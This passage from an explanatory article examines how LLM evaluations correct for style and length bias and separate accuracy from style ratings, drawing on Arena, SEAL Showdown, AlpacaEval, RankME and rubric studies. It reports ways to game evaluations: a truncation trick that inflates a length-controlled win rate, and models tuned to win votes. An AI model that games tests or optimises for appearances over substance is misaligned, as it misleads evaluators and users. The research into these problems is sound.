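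The uncorrected votes show larger differences. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of comparisons and negative ones in 78%. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues suspect that many of these comparisons came from users who had asked for an insult, with prompts such as "Roast me". In those cases the harsh tone was part of what the user wanted, so it was a matter of substance as well as style.

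Tone can also coincide with mistakes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives an example of a negative answer to a puzzle about Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. The chatbot tells the user that part of the question was unnecessary, then concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. A vote against this answer may have nothing to do with its tone, but the regression would still count it as evidence that voters dislike negativity.

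Arena, the company that now runs the site, still uses style control, which its *FAQ* describes as an extension of the Bradley–Terry model with additional features. When it was called LMArena, the company also published its ranking code with an example of the style-controlled leaderboard, so outsiders can see how changing the list of features affects the ranking.

Arena doesn't apply the correction everywhere. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 it made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for systems that search the web, because style had different effects there. The style-controlled ranking had presumably been the default before. Coefficients from one kind of task may therefore not suit another.

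In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through, and found two new biases in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured systems from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. Position is easier to correct for than length, because an answer's place on the screen has no bearing on its quality.

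### Loading time in SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) applies a similar correction to votes from the company's chat application. The application occasionally prompts a user to compare their current model's next answer with one from an unnamed model. The user can decline before seeing either answer. If they accept, both answers appear word by word, side by side, and the user picks one or calls both good or both bad.

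Scale AI's regression includes the differences between the two answers in token count, number of formatting elements, and loading time. A separate term accounts for any advantage of the model the user was already talking to. Unlike Arena, Scale AI does not divide the differences by the sum of the two answers' values, so a gap of 100 tokens counts the same between two short answers as between two long ones.

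An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The remaining comparisons were losses or ties. These are raw win rates, so they include any real advantage the longer answers had.

Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but acknowledges that a factor missing from the regression could explain the association.

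Each control moved different systems:

| System | Uncorrected rank | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and fell the most places under the length control. OpenAI's o3 rose four places under the formatting control, because it often answered in plain text where other systems used headings and lists. With all three controls applied together, o3's rank did not change.

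Controlling for loading time risks removing real differences in quality, because some of the preference for slow answers may be a preference for better ones. Scale AI found that Claude's "thinking" versions, which are slower because they work through a problem before answering, did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. The corrected ranking estimates how a thinking model would do if it answered as quickly as its rival, but the model might not have produced the same answer without the extra time.

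### The same correction for an automatic judge

Researchers had already used this kind of regression on an automatic judge. AlpacaEval is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline system. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimated what a system's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression with terms for the system, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to get the corrected win rate.

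The correction made the test harder to game. When the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, across 38 systems, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although a gain of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The corrected judge agreed more closely with Arena's human voters, but those voters also tended to favour long answers, and Arena had not yet introduced style control. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" for this reason. The closer agreement suggests that the judge had favoured length more than people did, but it doesn't establish whether either ranking was right about substance.

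The correction also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to the answers' shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%. This trick works because AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each system. It should be much less effective on Arena, where all systems share a coefficient that one system's answers can hardly change.

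### When the correction removes real quality

Style control treats everything associated with length as style, even if longer answers win because they are better. LMSYS gives the example of reasoning questions, where explaining each step can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. In the earlier calculation, the correction cut A's lead from 70 points to 24. If half of the length coefficient reflected better content, the lead should be about 47 points. The true share can't be determined from the votes alone.

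The regression avoids one version of this problem by giving each system its own strength, so the length coefficient doesn't rise merely because strong systems write more on average. But a system may write more than usual on questions where it can give more information, and its wins on those questions raise the coefficient. The correction then applies that coefficient to the average length gap between systems, so a system loses points for being consistently thorough.

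The uncertainty matters because the correction can increase the error as well as reduce it. If A and B were equally good on substance, the raw lead of 70 points would be entirely wrong, and correcting it to 24 would remove about 66% of the error. But if A's better content justified a lead of 60 points, the raw lead would be off by 10 points and the corrected one by 36.

In an independent analysis on a personal blog, Liu (2026) examined how far style acts as a proxy for system strength. Liu took about 98,000 votes from a public Arena dataset and tried to predict each winner using eleven features of length, formatting and tone, but no information about content. The predictions ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

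Liu then looked only at votes between systems whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. The score fell to 58.5%, and the coefficient for word count dropped from 0.58 to 0.14. This suggests that much of the apparent benefit of length came from stronger systems writing more. Formatting, such as paragraphs and bullet points, mattered relatively more in these votes.

Liu overstates the data in concluding that formatting decides the winner when systems are evenly matched, because a score of 58.5% leaves most of the outcome unexplained. Comparing evenly matched systems also doesn't control for the quality of individual answers. Two equally strong systems can answer a particular question unequally well, and the better answer may also be better organised.

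LMSYS acknowledged from the start that its analysis was observational and that length and quality might be correlated. It described style control as a first step and planned randomised trials of length and formatting. Eight months later, Chen and colleagues still described their analysis as observational and gave the same warning about hidden links between tone and quality. LMSYS also noted that deciding which features count as distortions is partly a matter of interpretation.

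The corrected ranking still has a more modest use. Dubois and colleagues say their method assumes that the evaluator wants to compare systems as if they wrote equally long answers. A company that will limit its chatbot to short replies may want that comparison, but the regression only predicts the result. The company could measure it by testing the systems with a word limit. Someone who will use a system at its normal length may learn more from the raw votes.

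Outside evidence doesn't yet show that adjusted rankings are more accurate. In the Compar:IA analysis, a similar adjustment changed many systems' ranks, but the adjusted ranking didn't match capability tests any better. A stronger check would be to collect votes on questions with known answers and compare the adjusted and unadjusted rankings with the systems' accuracy on those questions.

### Missing features and unchanged votes

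Style control adjusts only for the features on its list. The 2024 version left out tone, and the longer 2025 list still omits confident phrasing and the number of references, which was associated with votes in Search Arena. Style control also uses one coefficient per feature, so it treats each extra unit of length as having the same effect on the odds. But in the Indian-language votes, the advantage of longer answers shrank once the difference in length passed 100 words.

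Developers have a reason to look for features that the regression omits. In a 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena described the experimental Llama 4 Maverick as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A system that learns from votes can pick up any habit voters reward, whether or not the regression includes it. Adding features closes some of these gaps, but each addition can also remove more real quality if good answers tend to share the feature.

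Correcting for style changes the systems' scores but leaves the individual votes as they were. If two systems are equally strong and their answers differ in length by one unit, the length-only model predicts that the longer answers will win about 57 of 100 votes. It attributes about seven of those wins to length but can't identify which ones. If a voter picked a long wrong answer over a short correct one, the dataset still records the wrong answer as the winner.

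A reward model trained on the original votes can learn to reward length even if the public ranking corrects for it, because each vote serves as a separate training example. Arena publishes some of its votes for research. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it also shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with their developers to help improve them. In July 2026, Arena announced in its *Product Changelog* that it now also ranks systems with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences, so a bias in the votes could also affect rankings through these models.

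Dubois and colleagues suggest also using their adjustment in preference training. They cite work on reward models that learn to predict length separately from quality, so that developers can discard the length part. Both approaches change the reward model's scores but not the votes, so developers must still decide how much of the preference for longer answers is deserved.

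## Rating correctness and style separately

Style control adjusts the scores after people have voted. Evaluators can also ask raters separately which answer is more accurate and which is better written. If raters can reward good writing on its own scale, they may stop rewarding it when they judge correctness.

In the earlier Suez Canal example, a rater may know that the canal opened in 1869 and still vote for the wrong answer because its headings and extra facts make it more useful overall. A single vote can't record both judgments. With separate questions about accuracy and presentation, the rater can choose the short answer for accuracy and the long one for presentation, and an evaluator interested in correctness can count only the accuracy vote.

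Separate ratings solve the problem for a rater who has noticed the mistake. Another rater may find the date 1859 more believable because the answer looks professional, and a third may not know when the canal opened and not look it up. Both can vote for the wrong answer on accuracy as well as style.

### The halo effect

The second rater shows a halo effect, in which one quality affects the rating of another. A rater who has just given an answer five out of five for style may hesitate to give it one out of five for accuracy. Good style can also make the claims seem more credible while the rater is still reading. Hiding the earlier scores prevents only the hesitation.

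A correlation between two ratings doesn't by itself show a halo effect, because some qualities really occur together. For example, a writer who understands a subject may explain it both correctly and clearly. Researchers call this real correlation true halo, and any correlation that raters add illusory halo.

In *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2015) tried to separate illusory from true halo in the scores of students' explanatory essays. Four groups of raters each scored a single quality, a fifth group scored several, and a sixth gave one overall score. They found signs of illusory halo when one rater scored several qualities of the same essay. They could distinguish at most two underlying qualities in the scores, so a form with four scales may provide far less than four separate measurements.

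Reviews of AI research ideas may show a halo effect. In the follow-up study by Si and colleagues, the AI ideas scored much lower for effectiveness as finished papers than as proposals. Their novelty scores fell too, although disappointing results don't make an idea less original. Disappointment with the results may have lowered the novelty scores, but the papers had different reviewers from the proposals. The papers' reviewers saw more detail and may have recognised more overlap with earlier work.

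### Four ways to separate the ratings

Evaluators can separate the ratings to different degrees:

| Version | What can still influence the accuracy rating | Readings of each answer for three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Several scales on one screen | The writing style and the rater's other scores, which are in view | 1 |
| Scales in sequence | The writing style and the rater's memory of earlier scores | 1, or more if the rater rereads |
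| Separate tasks | The writing style and, if one person does several tasks, some memory of the answer | 3 |
| Separate raters for each dimension | The writing style | 3, by different people |

In the second version, the evaluator can ask about accuracy first and lock the score before the style question appears. The style score then can't affect the accuracy score, though the accuracy score can still affect the style score. With separate tasks, a rater might judge accuracy in one session and style in another. The evaluator can turn this into the fourth version by letting each rater take only one task.

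Even in the fourth version, raters see the writing style, because they have to read an answer to judge whether it is correct. Using separate raters therefore doesn't prevent polished writing from making a false claim seem credible.

### Restaurant descriptions rated together and apart

In *RankME* (2018), Novikova and colleagues compared ratings collected on one screen with ratings collected in separate tasks. They used three language programs, much simpler than today's chatbots, that turned restaurant data into text. For instance, given the name Cotto, the type "coffee shop" and the location "near The Bakers", a program might write, "Cotto is a coffee shop located near The Bakers."

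The researchers took 100 texts from each program and had three crowd workers rate each text on three qualities:

- **Informativeness:** whether the text gave all the useful information in the data.
- **Naturalness:** whether a native speaker could have written it.
- **Quality:** how good it was overall, considering grammar, fluency, adequacy and other important factors.

In the first setup, workers saw the data and the text and rated all three qualities in one task. In the second, workers rated each quality in a separate task, and those rating naturalness did not see the data.

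Novikova and colleagues tried both setups with three kinds of scale. The first was an ordinary six-point scale. In the second, called magnitude estimation, workers scored each text against a reference text with a fixed score. If the reference had 100 points, a text that seemed twice as good would get 200. The third, RankME, used the same open-ended numbers but had workers score the texts from all the programs relative to one another.

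The correlations changed considerably:

| Pair of qualities | Scale | Rated together | Rated apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | Six-point | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| | Magnitude estimation | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| | RankME | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | Six-point | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| | Magnitude estimation | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| | RankME | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | Six-point | 0.15 | −0.18 |
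| | Magnitude estimation | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| | RankME | 0.09 | −0.08 |

The correlation between naturalness and overall quality disappeared when workers rated them separately. Machine translation researchers had already found high correlations between ratings collected together, and Novikova and colleagues cite a 2007 evaluation by Callison-Burch and colleagues as an example.

However, the correlation between informativeness and quality rose on all three scales. The researchers suggest that the two stayed closely linked because workers saw the restaurant data in both tasks. Workers may have judged overall quality mainly by checking whether the text matched that data.

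This might also explain why quality ratings were unrelated to naturalness. The quality question included an instruction to consider fluency, so more natural texts should have scored somewhat higher if workers had followed it. The near-zero correlation may mean that they ignored part of the question.

The second setup both separated the tasks and hid the data from the naturalness raters, so the experiment can't show how much each change lowered the correlations.

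Rating the qualities apart also made workers agree more with one another in most cases. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly:

| Quality | Six-point scale, together | Six-point scale, apart | RankME, together | RankME, apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
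| Quality | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

These figures offer a way to check for halo. If ratings contain random errors, the correlation between two qualities should follow roughly this formula:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{rel}_1 \times \text{rel}_2}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the qualities themselves, and $\text{rel}_1$ and $\text{rel}_2$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of ratings. On the six-point scale, the reliabilities of naturalness and quality were 0.07 and 0.02 when workers rated them together. Even a perfect true correlation would therefore produce an observed correlation of only about 0.04. If the analysts averaged the three workers' scores first, this maximum would be about 0.10.

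The observed correlation was 0.54. Most of this correlation probably came from the workers, because if the texts had caused it, different workers should have agreed much more on which texts were natural and which were good. A halo effect would produce this pattern, and so would strict workers who gave low scores on every scale.

### What a low correlation proves

The drop in correlation suggests that separate tasks reduced the halo effect, but it doesn't show that the ratings became more accurate. Novikova and colleagues had no correct answers for naturalness or overall quality to compare the ratings with. Better agreement between workers doesn't prove accuracy either, because workers can share the same mistake.

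Suppose three raters each judge which answer is more accurate in 100 pairs. Only one answer in each pair is correct, and it is the better-written one in 50 of the pairs. The first rater always picks the better-written answer, the second tosses a coin, and the third checks every fact.

| Rater | Pairs in which the accuracy vote goes to the better-written answer | Correct accuracy votes |
|---|---|---|
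| Follows the style | 100 | 50 |
| Tosses a coin | about 50 | about 50 |
| Checks the facts | 50 | 100 |

The accuracy votes of the second and third raters are equally unrelated to style, but only the third rater's votes are useful. Replacing the first rater with the second would eliminate the correlation with style without removing any error.

Accuracy and style ratings can also be highly correlated when every rating is right. If the better-written answer is the correct one in 80 of the 100 pairs, a rater who checks every fact will vote for it on accuracy 80 times. An evaluator who mistook this true halo for illusory halo and tried to remove it would make the ratings worse. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to know which answers are correct.

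### Hiding the facts from style raters

Novikova and colleagues used separate tasks again in the E2E NLG Challenge, a competition for programs that write restaurant descriptions. The challenge attracted 62 systems from 17 institutions, and crowd workers rated the 20 main entries and a baseline system. Workers saw five texts based on the same data and scored them relative to one another (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019, *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*).

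In one task, workers rated overall quality and could see the restaurant data. In the other, they rated naturalness without seeing the data, so that they couldn't mark down a fluent text for leaving something out. There was no separate task for informativeness, because the systems' training examples didn't always include every item of data.

The two tasks produced very different rankings. A system called Sheff2 came first for naturalness but shared last place for overall quality. In one case, the data described Clowns as a coffee shop, gave its customer rating as 3 out of 5, and placed it close to All Bar One. Sheff2 wrote, "Clowns is a pub near All Bar One." A native speaker could have written this sentence, but it gets the type of business wrong and omits the rating. It scored 20 for quality, while two complete and correct descriptions in the same comparison scored 100.

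Human raters also checked whether the texts matched the data. They judged only 26% of Sheff2's texts fully correct and found omissions in 62%. TR2, a system that filled in templates, had the reverse problem. Raters judged 73% of its texts fully correct, but it tied for last in naturalness. A developer could not have learned from a single score that the two systems needed different fixes.

The overall winner, Slug, did well on both scales. In *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge*, Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2018) observe that neural systems that checked their output against the data before choosing a text scored well on quality, while those without such a check made up the bottom two groups.

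Raters don't need to know the facts to judge whether a sentence sounds natural, so hiding the data could protect the naturalness ratings from that knowledge. Protecting correctness ratings from style is much harder, because raters have to read a sentence to judge whether it is true, and they see its style when they do. To hide the style, an evaluator would have to rewrite the text or extract its claims, and either step could change the meaning.

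A separate question about facts doesn't guarantee careful checking either. Dušek and colleagues also searched every text for the required facts with a computer program:

| System | Fully correct according to human raters | Fully correct according to the program |
|---|---|---|
| TUDA | 74% | 100% |
| Slug | 74% | 91% |
| TR2 | 73% | 66% |
| Sheff2 | 26% | 5% |

Such a program can misread unusual wording, but TUDA inserted the data into templates its developers had written by hand, so a score near 100% is plausible. Human raters nonetheless found additions in 19% of TUDA's texts and omissions in 7%. If the program was right about Sheff2, at least 21 of every 100 Sheff2 texts were wrong or incomplete but raters accepted them. These texts were a sentence or two long and were based on at most eight data items, so checking a chatbot's answer would be considerably harder.

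### Wu and Aji's separate accuracy scores

Wu and Aji tested separate ratings on chatbot-style answers. They prepared correct and deliberately flawed answers to 40 questions, each in a long and a short form. They proposed the Multi-Elo Rating System, which scores each system separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language.

Wu and Aji started with a published set of 80 questions and removed those on mathematics, coding and estimation, which require expertise, and those on creative writing and role-play, which depend on taste. They told GPT-4 to list each factual error separately and explain it, which made it easier to check that the answers contained the intended errors. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major errors included false facts and bad advice, such as a recommendation to relieve stress with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

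The 12 versions form 66 pairs, which made 5,280 comparisons across 40 questions and both orders of presentation. The researchers hired 377 crowd workers in the United States, each of whom had completed over 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. No worker judged more than 20 pairs. The 20 experts each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but the researchers did not choose them for their knowledge of the subjects. Each expert judged ten pairs in about 20 minutes.

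For the separate ratings, people saw both answers on one screen with three questions below them, one each on accuracy, helpfulness and language. For each, they chose the first answer, the second answer or a tie. Accuracy meant factual correctness and logical consistency. Helpfulness meant relevance to the question and depth, and language covered clarity, coherence, grammar, syntax and tone.

A program then calculated three separate sets of Elo scores, so a version could gain points for accuracy and lose points for language in the same comparison. The researchers repeated the basic calculation 10,000 times with the comparisons in different orders to even out the effect of order.

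Separate accuracy scores didn't help the crowd workers. The table compares short correct answers with long answers that contained several major errors:

| Judge | Question | Short, correct | Long, major errors | Expected score of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Overall | 970 | 1025 | 42% |
| Crowd workers | Accuracy | 963 | about 1030 | 40% |
| Experts | Overall | 1029 | 892 | 69% |
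| Experts | Accuracy | 1040 | 963 | 61% |
| GPT-4 (automatic judge) | Overall | 1096 | 861 | 79% |
| GPT-4 (automatic judge) | Accuracy | 1158 | 794 | 89% |

The expected scores follow from the Elo formula, counting each tie as half a win. The figure of about 1030 follows from the crowd's other eleven accuracy scores, because the twelve average 1000.

The crowd thus rated long answers with major errors as more accurate than short correct ones. They also scored short answers with major errors at 955, almost the same as short correct answers, at 963. Asking about accuracy separately reduced the average advantage of long answers over short ones from 92 Elo points to 64, but length still affected the accuracy ratings more than major errors did. The penalty for major errors also fell, from 66 points to about 26 among long answers and from 33 to 8 among short ones.

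Some crowd raters may have counted completeness as part of accuracy. This would explain part of the 64-point advantage for long answers, but not the small penalty for major errors in answers of equal length.

The experts put the short correct answers ahead on accuracy, but by less than in their overall scores. With so few expert comparisons, the change could easily be due to chance. Wu and Aji conclude that the experts had already prioritized facts when judging answers overall, so a separate scale had less to correct.

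### How much error the separate scale removed

These scores allow a rough estimate of the share of error removed. In the overall ratings, crowd workers gave the correct answer an expected score of 42% when the answer with major errors was longer. When both answers were the same length, the expected score was 59% for long pairs and 55% for short ones, or 57% on average. The separate accuracy question produced 40%:

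$$\frac{40.5 - 42.1}{57.1 - 42.1} = -11\%$$

The negative result means that error rose slightly, but the increase is small enough to be due to chance. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 67%.

Both figures are approximate. They come from Elo scores instead of the original votes, and the longer answers differed in content as well as length. The overall question also asked about helpfulness and level of detail, so a vote for the wrong answer there was not always a mistake about accuracy. Some of GPT-4's improvement may reflect the more specific question.

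The crowd workers answered all three questions on one screen, the weakest version of the design, while GPT-4's scores came from three separate requests. Separate tasks might have helped the workers more, but Wu and Aji didn't test this.

They did test both versions with GPT-4. The results below give the expected score of the factually correct answer in two kinds of pair:

| GPT-4's instructions | Short correct answer against long answer with one minor error | Answer with bad grammar against answer with major factual errors, both long |
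|---|---|---|
| One overall judgment | 14% | 37% |
| Accuracy, helpfulness and language in one request | 39% | 65% |
| Accuracy in its own request | 55% | 78% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether GPT-4 judges the qualities together, so comparing them isolates the effect of separation better than comparing overall quality with accuracy does. Wu and Aji suspect that GPT-4's judgments of the qualities influenced one another in the combined request, even though they had told it to judge each one independently.

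Separate requests didn't eliminate this influence. On the language scale, GPT-4 gave long correct answers 1415 and long answers with major factual errors 995, although the researchers hadn't planted language mistakes in either. The definition of language included clarity and coherence, and strange advice may seem less coherent. Still, the 420-point difference suggests that factual errors affected the language scores. Having a different judge rate each quality would not prevent this, because each judge would still see the errors in the text.

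### Raters who don't check the facts

The GPT-4 results depend on the model detecting at least some of the planted errors. A person who doesn't notice an error can only rate accuracy from an impression based on length, confidence or tone, and a separate accuracy scale doesn't make that impression more reliable.

Wu and Aji found that crowd workers generally noticed only glaring factual errors. To make workers read properly, the researchers prevented them from submitting a vote during the first 20 seconds. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 83 words in that time, but two long answers together contain about 200, and looking up a claim would take longer still.

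The crowd workers' low attention may also have affected the other scales. On language, they rated long correct answers 1036 and long answers with at least five major grammar or fluency mistakes 991, so the well-written answer had an expected score of only 56%. People who barely distinguish good grammar from bad may not judge facts any more carefully.

Crowd workers and experts agreed barely more often than expected by chance in the overall comparisons (Cohen's kappa 0.08). Kappa doesn't measure which group was right, but the experts penalised major errors much more heavily. On the accuracy scale, experts scored long answers with major errors 217 points lower than correct long answers (963 versus 1180), while the crowd scored them about 26 points lower.

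Subject experts can make a separate accuracy scale more useful. In the study of advice after spinal surgery, answer length was related to the experts' quality ratings but not to their accuracy ratings. The experts may have judged accuracy independently, but the study can't establish this, since longer and shorter answers may have been equally accurate.

An evaluator can test in advance whether raters can spot factual errors by including some answers with known errors. If raters can't identify them when both answers in a pair have the same length and style, they need more time, reference material or expertise. Scoring against itemised criteria or checking one claim at a time can also direct their attention to the facts.

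### The extra cost

Putting three scales on one screen adds a few clicks, and more time if raters think carefully about each question. With separate tasks, raters have to read the answers again for each one. If a comparison takes two minutes, as it did for Wu and Aji's experts, judging all 5,280 pairs once takes 176 hours. Three separate tasks take 528 hours, not counting time spent looking up facts.

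The restaurant competition was much cheaper, at $314 for all the ratings, which took 235 hours to collect on the crowdsourcing website. Workers produced 2,979 rankings for quality and 4,239 for naturalness, each covering five texts. If all rankings cost the same, the separate naturalness task accounted for about $184 of the total. The texts were very short, though, and having qualified people judge long answers would cost far more.

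An evaluator can save money by using different raters for different dimensions. Experts might judge only accuracy, while less expensive raters judge clarity and tone. The two groups can work at the same time, and experts don't spend time on questions that most readers can answer.

Separate scores also don't determine which system to choose. Suppose system A leads B by 40 points on accuracy but trails by 60 on language. With equal weights, B's average is 10 points higher. If accuracy counts for 70%, A leads by 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 points. Wu and Aji advise against combining the dimensions because the importance of each depends on the task. An accurate explanation of black holes may be useless to an eight-year-old if it is too complicated, while a draft email with a wrong detail may still save its sender some work.

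## Scoring against a list of criteria

A rater with a separate accuracy scale still has to give the whole answer a single score, and Wu and Aji's crowd workers often did so without noticing the planted errors. In itemised scoring, raters instead mark specific points on a list, such as whether the answer includes a required fact, makes a particular false claim or leaves out a warning. They don't rate the answer overall, and the evaluator calculates its score from their marks.

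Researchers call a list of scoring criteria a rubric. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, has a rubric for every conversation. Each item has one criterion and a number of points, which can be negative, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. An automatic judge scores the answers in HealthBench, but people can use the same kind of rubric.

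### One answer in five claims

Someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can take for a headache. In this invented example, the answer has a bold heading and a friendly, confident tone, and it makes five claims:

| Claim | Check against UK dosing advice |
|---|---|
| Paracetamol can relieve a headache | Correct |
| One dose is one or two 500 mg tablets | Correct |
| Doses should be at least four hours apart | Correct |
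| The limit is twelve tablets in 24 hours | False (the limit is eight) |
| It can be taken with or without food | Correct |

A rater who judged the answer as a whole might score it highly, because it looks careful and most of it is right. With the claims listed, the rater only has to compare "twelve" with the "eight" in the reference. The heading and tone don't affect that comparison, and the rater needs no medical knowledge to make it.

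But checking the claims in the table doesn't show what the answer leaves out. Many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, so someone who takes one with paracetamol can exceed the limit without realising, and the answer doesn't mention this. To catch such omissions, the evaluator also needs a list of required points, preferably written before anyone reads the answer.

That list will have gaps of its own. If its author forgets that adults who weigh less than 50 kg may need a lower dose, an answer gets no credit for mentioning it. The list also won't show that the daily limit is buried at the end of a long paragraph, unless one of its items covers this.

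The wording of an item determines how much a rater's impressions can affect the score. A rater can check "states a limit of eight tablets in 24 hours" by looking for a number, while "gives safe advice on dosage" calls for a general verdict, which a polished answer can influence. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites earlier assessment research that found vague criteria can lead raters back to overall impressions.

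Physicians also agree less on items that require judgment. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues had three physicians mark 1,296 items on answers about laboratory reports. They compared each physician's marks with a reference based on the other two, and the average kappa was 0.81. On items about whether the answer had applied medical evidence correctly to the patient, the kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69.

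People who write criteria for the same question produce different lists. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), independent writers listed an average of 10.7 criteria per question, and two lists for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria.

The choice of list can matter more than the choice of rater. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced raters chose between answers in 100 cases. They were right 92.0% of the time with lists written by people and 61.0% with lists written by a language model. Human-written lists did worse in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), where five experts compared different lists for the same questions. Lists that pooled points from several research reports won 70% of their comparisons, and lists written by people won 28%. This suggests that a single author overlooks points that other experts consider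 important, but the experts only judged which list they preferred, so it doesn't show that pooled lists lead to more accurate scores.

### Lawyers who used both methods

In the legal study described earlier, Yang and colleagues had the lawyers alternate between itemised scoring and pairwise choice from task to task, so the two methods can be compared directly. For each task, a lawyer either scored an excellent, a good and an intermediate document against the rubric or compared three such documents in pairs.

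| | Pairwise choice | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Intended better document came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
| Tasks in which "excellent" ranked above "intermediate" after pooling all lawyers | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

The 54.2% comes from comparing the rubric scores a lawyer gave to two documents, with a tie counted as half. It is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The pooled result is stronger evidence against the rubrics, because combining many lawyers' scores should have averaged out individual mistakes. Recruiting more lawyers won't help if the rubric items don't capture the difference between two documents.

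Ties on individual items explain much of this. The researchers compared pairs of documents of different quality on each item that awards points, and about three quarters of these comparisons were ties. When an excellent and an intermediate document received different marks on an item, the excellent one scored higher only 57% of the time.

If an item awards a point for identifying the clause triggered by a change of control, a document that only names the clause scores the same as one that also explains what it means for the client. Some of the rubrics were also very short, including one with two items, which left little room for scores to differ. In a sample of 84 items, 80% related to the qualities that the researchers had varied, but mostly to completeness, so the rubrics may have measured little of the documents' judgment or nuance.

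Penalties for errors weren't the cause, because when Yang and colleagues ignored all deductions, the lawyers' scores put the excellent documents above the intermediate ones in only 19 tasks instead of 17. Deductions mattered more for GPT-5.4, an automatic judge. It gave better documents more points but also deducted more from them, perhaps because longer documents contain more possible faults. It scored the excellent documents above the intermediate ones in 83% of tasks without deductions, compared with 37% with them.

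Differences in document length contributed to pairwise choice's clear advantage in these figures. Using the length inversion, the lawyers' estimated success rate for documents of equal length was 57.0%, less than three points above the rubrics' 54.2%. Length may also explain part of the speed advantage.

The rubrics' 54.2% was still close to guessing, even though it also came from documents whose length matched their intended quality. The two estimates also cover different sets of pairs, since only twelve lawyers took part in the inversion and every pair included an excellent document. Nobody scored the lengthened documents against the rubrics, so the study can't show how strongly length affects rubric scores or what share of error itemised scoring removes.

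Unexpectedly, lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the document intended to be better in only 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years chose it in 74.3%. Senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, or they may value qualities that the researchers' instructions to the model didn't cover. They did no better with the rubrics, choosing the intended document in 50.6% of comparisons.

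### Clinicians' votes and safety ratings

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to collect more than pairwise votes. It analyses judgments from MOOVE, a platform on which clinicians evaluate AI answers to medical questions. More than 730 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 language models, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 meant an answer had notable problems and could mislead, and −2 meant it was dangerous or seriously misleading. These criteria are broad dimensions, not itemised lists, but they let the researchers compare a clinician's vote with the same clinician's view of safety.

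GPT-OSS 120B ranked first in the votes, yet 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were −1 or lower. The figure was 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second, and 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked second to last. The rank correlation between preference and the share of these low ratings is close to zero when calculated from the published rates for twelve models, but a chart in the paper gives −0.64.

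This comparison is weak because the models didn't all answer the same questions. For instance, models that can read images received more of the difficult cases with ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity).

Individual votes allow a fairer test, because one clinician rated both answers to the same question. Elhassan and colleagues had complete data for 5,168 comparisons:

| Clinician's rating of the preferred answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
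|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other answer | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| Equal | 42.0% | 36.9% |
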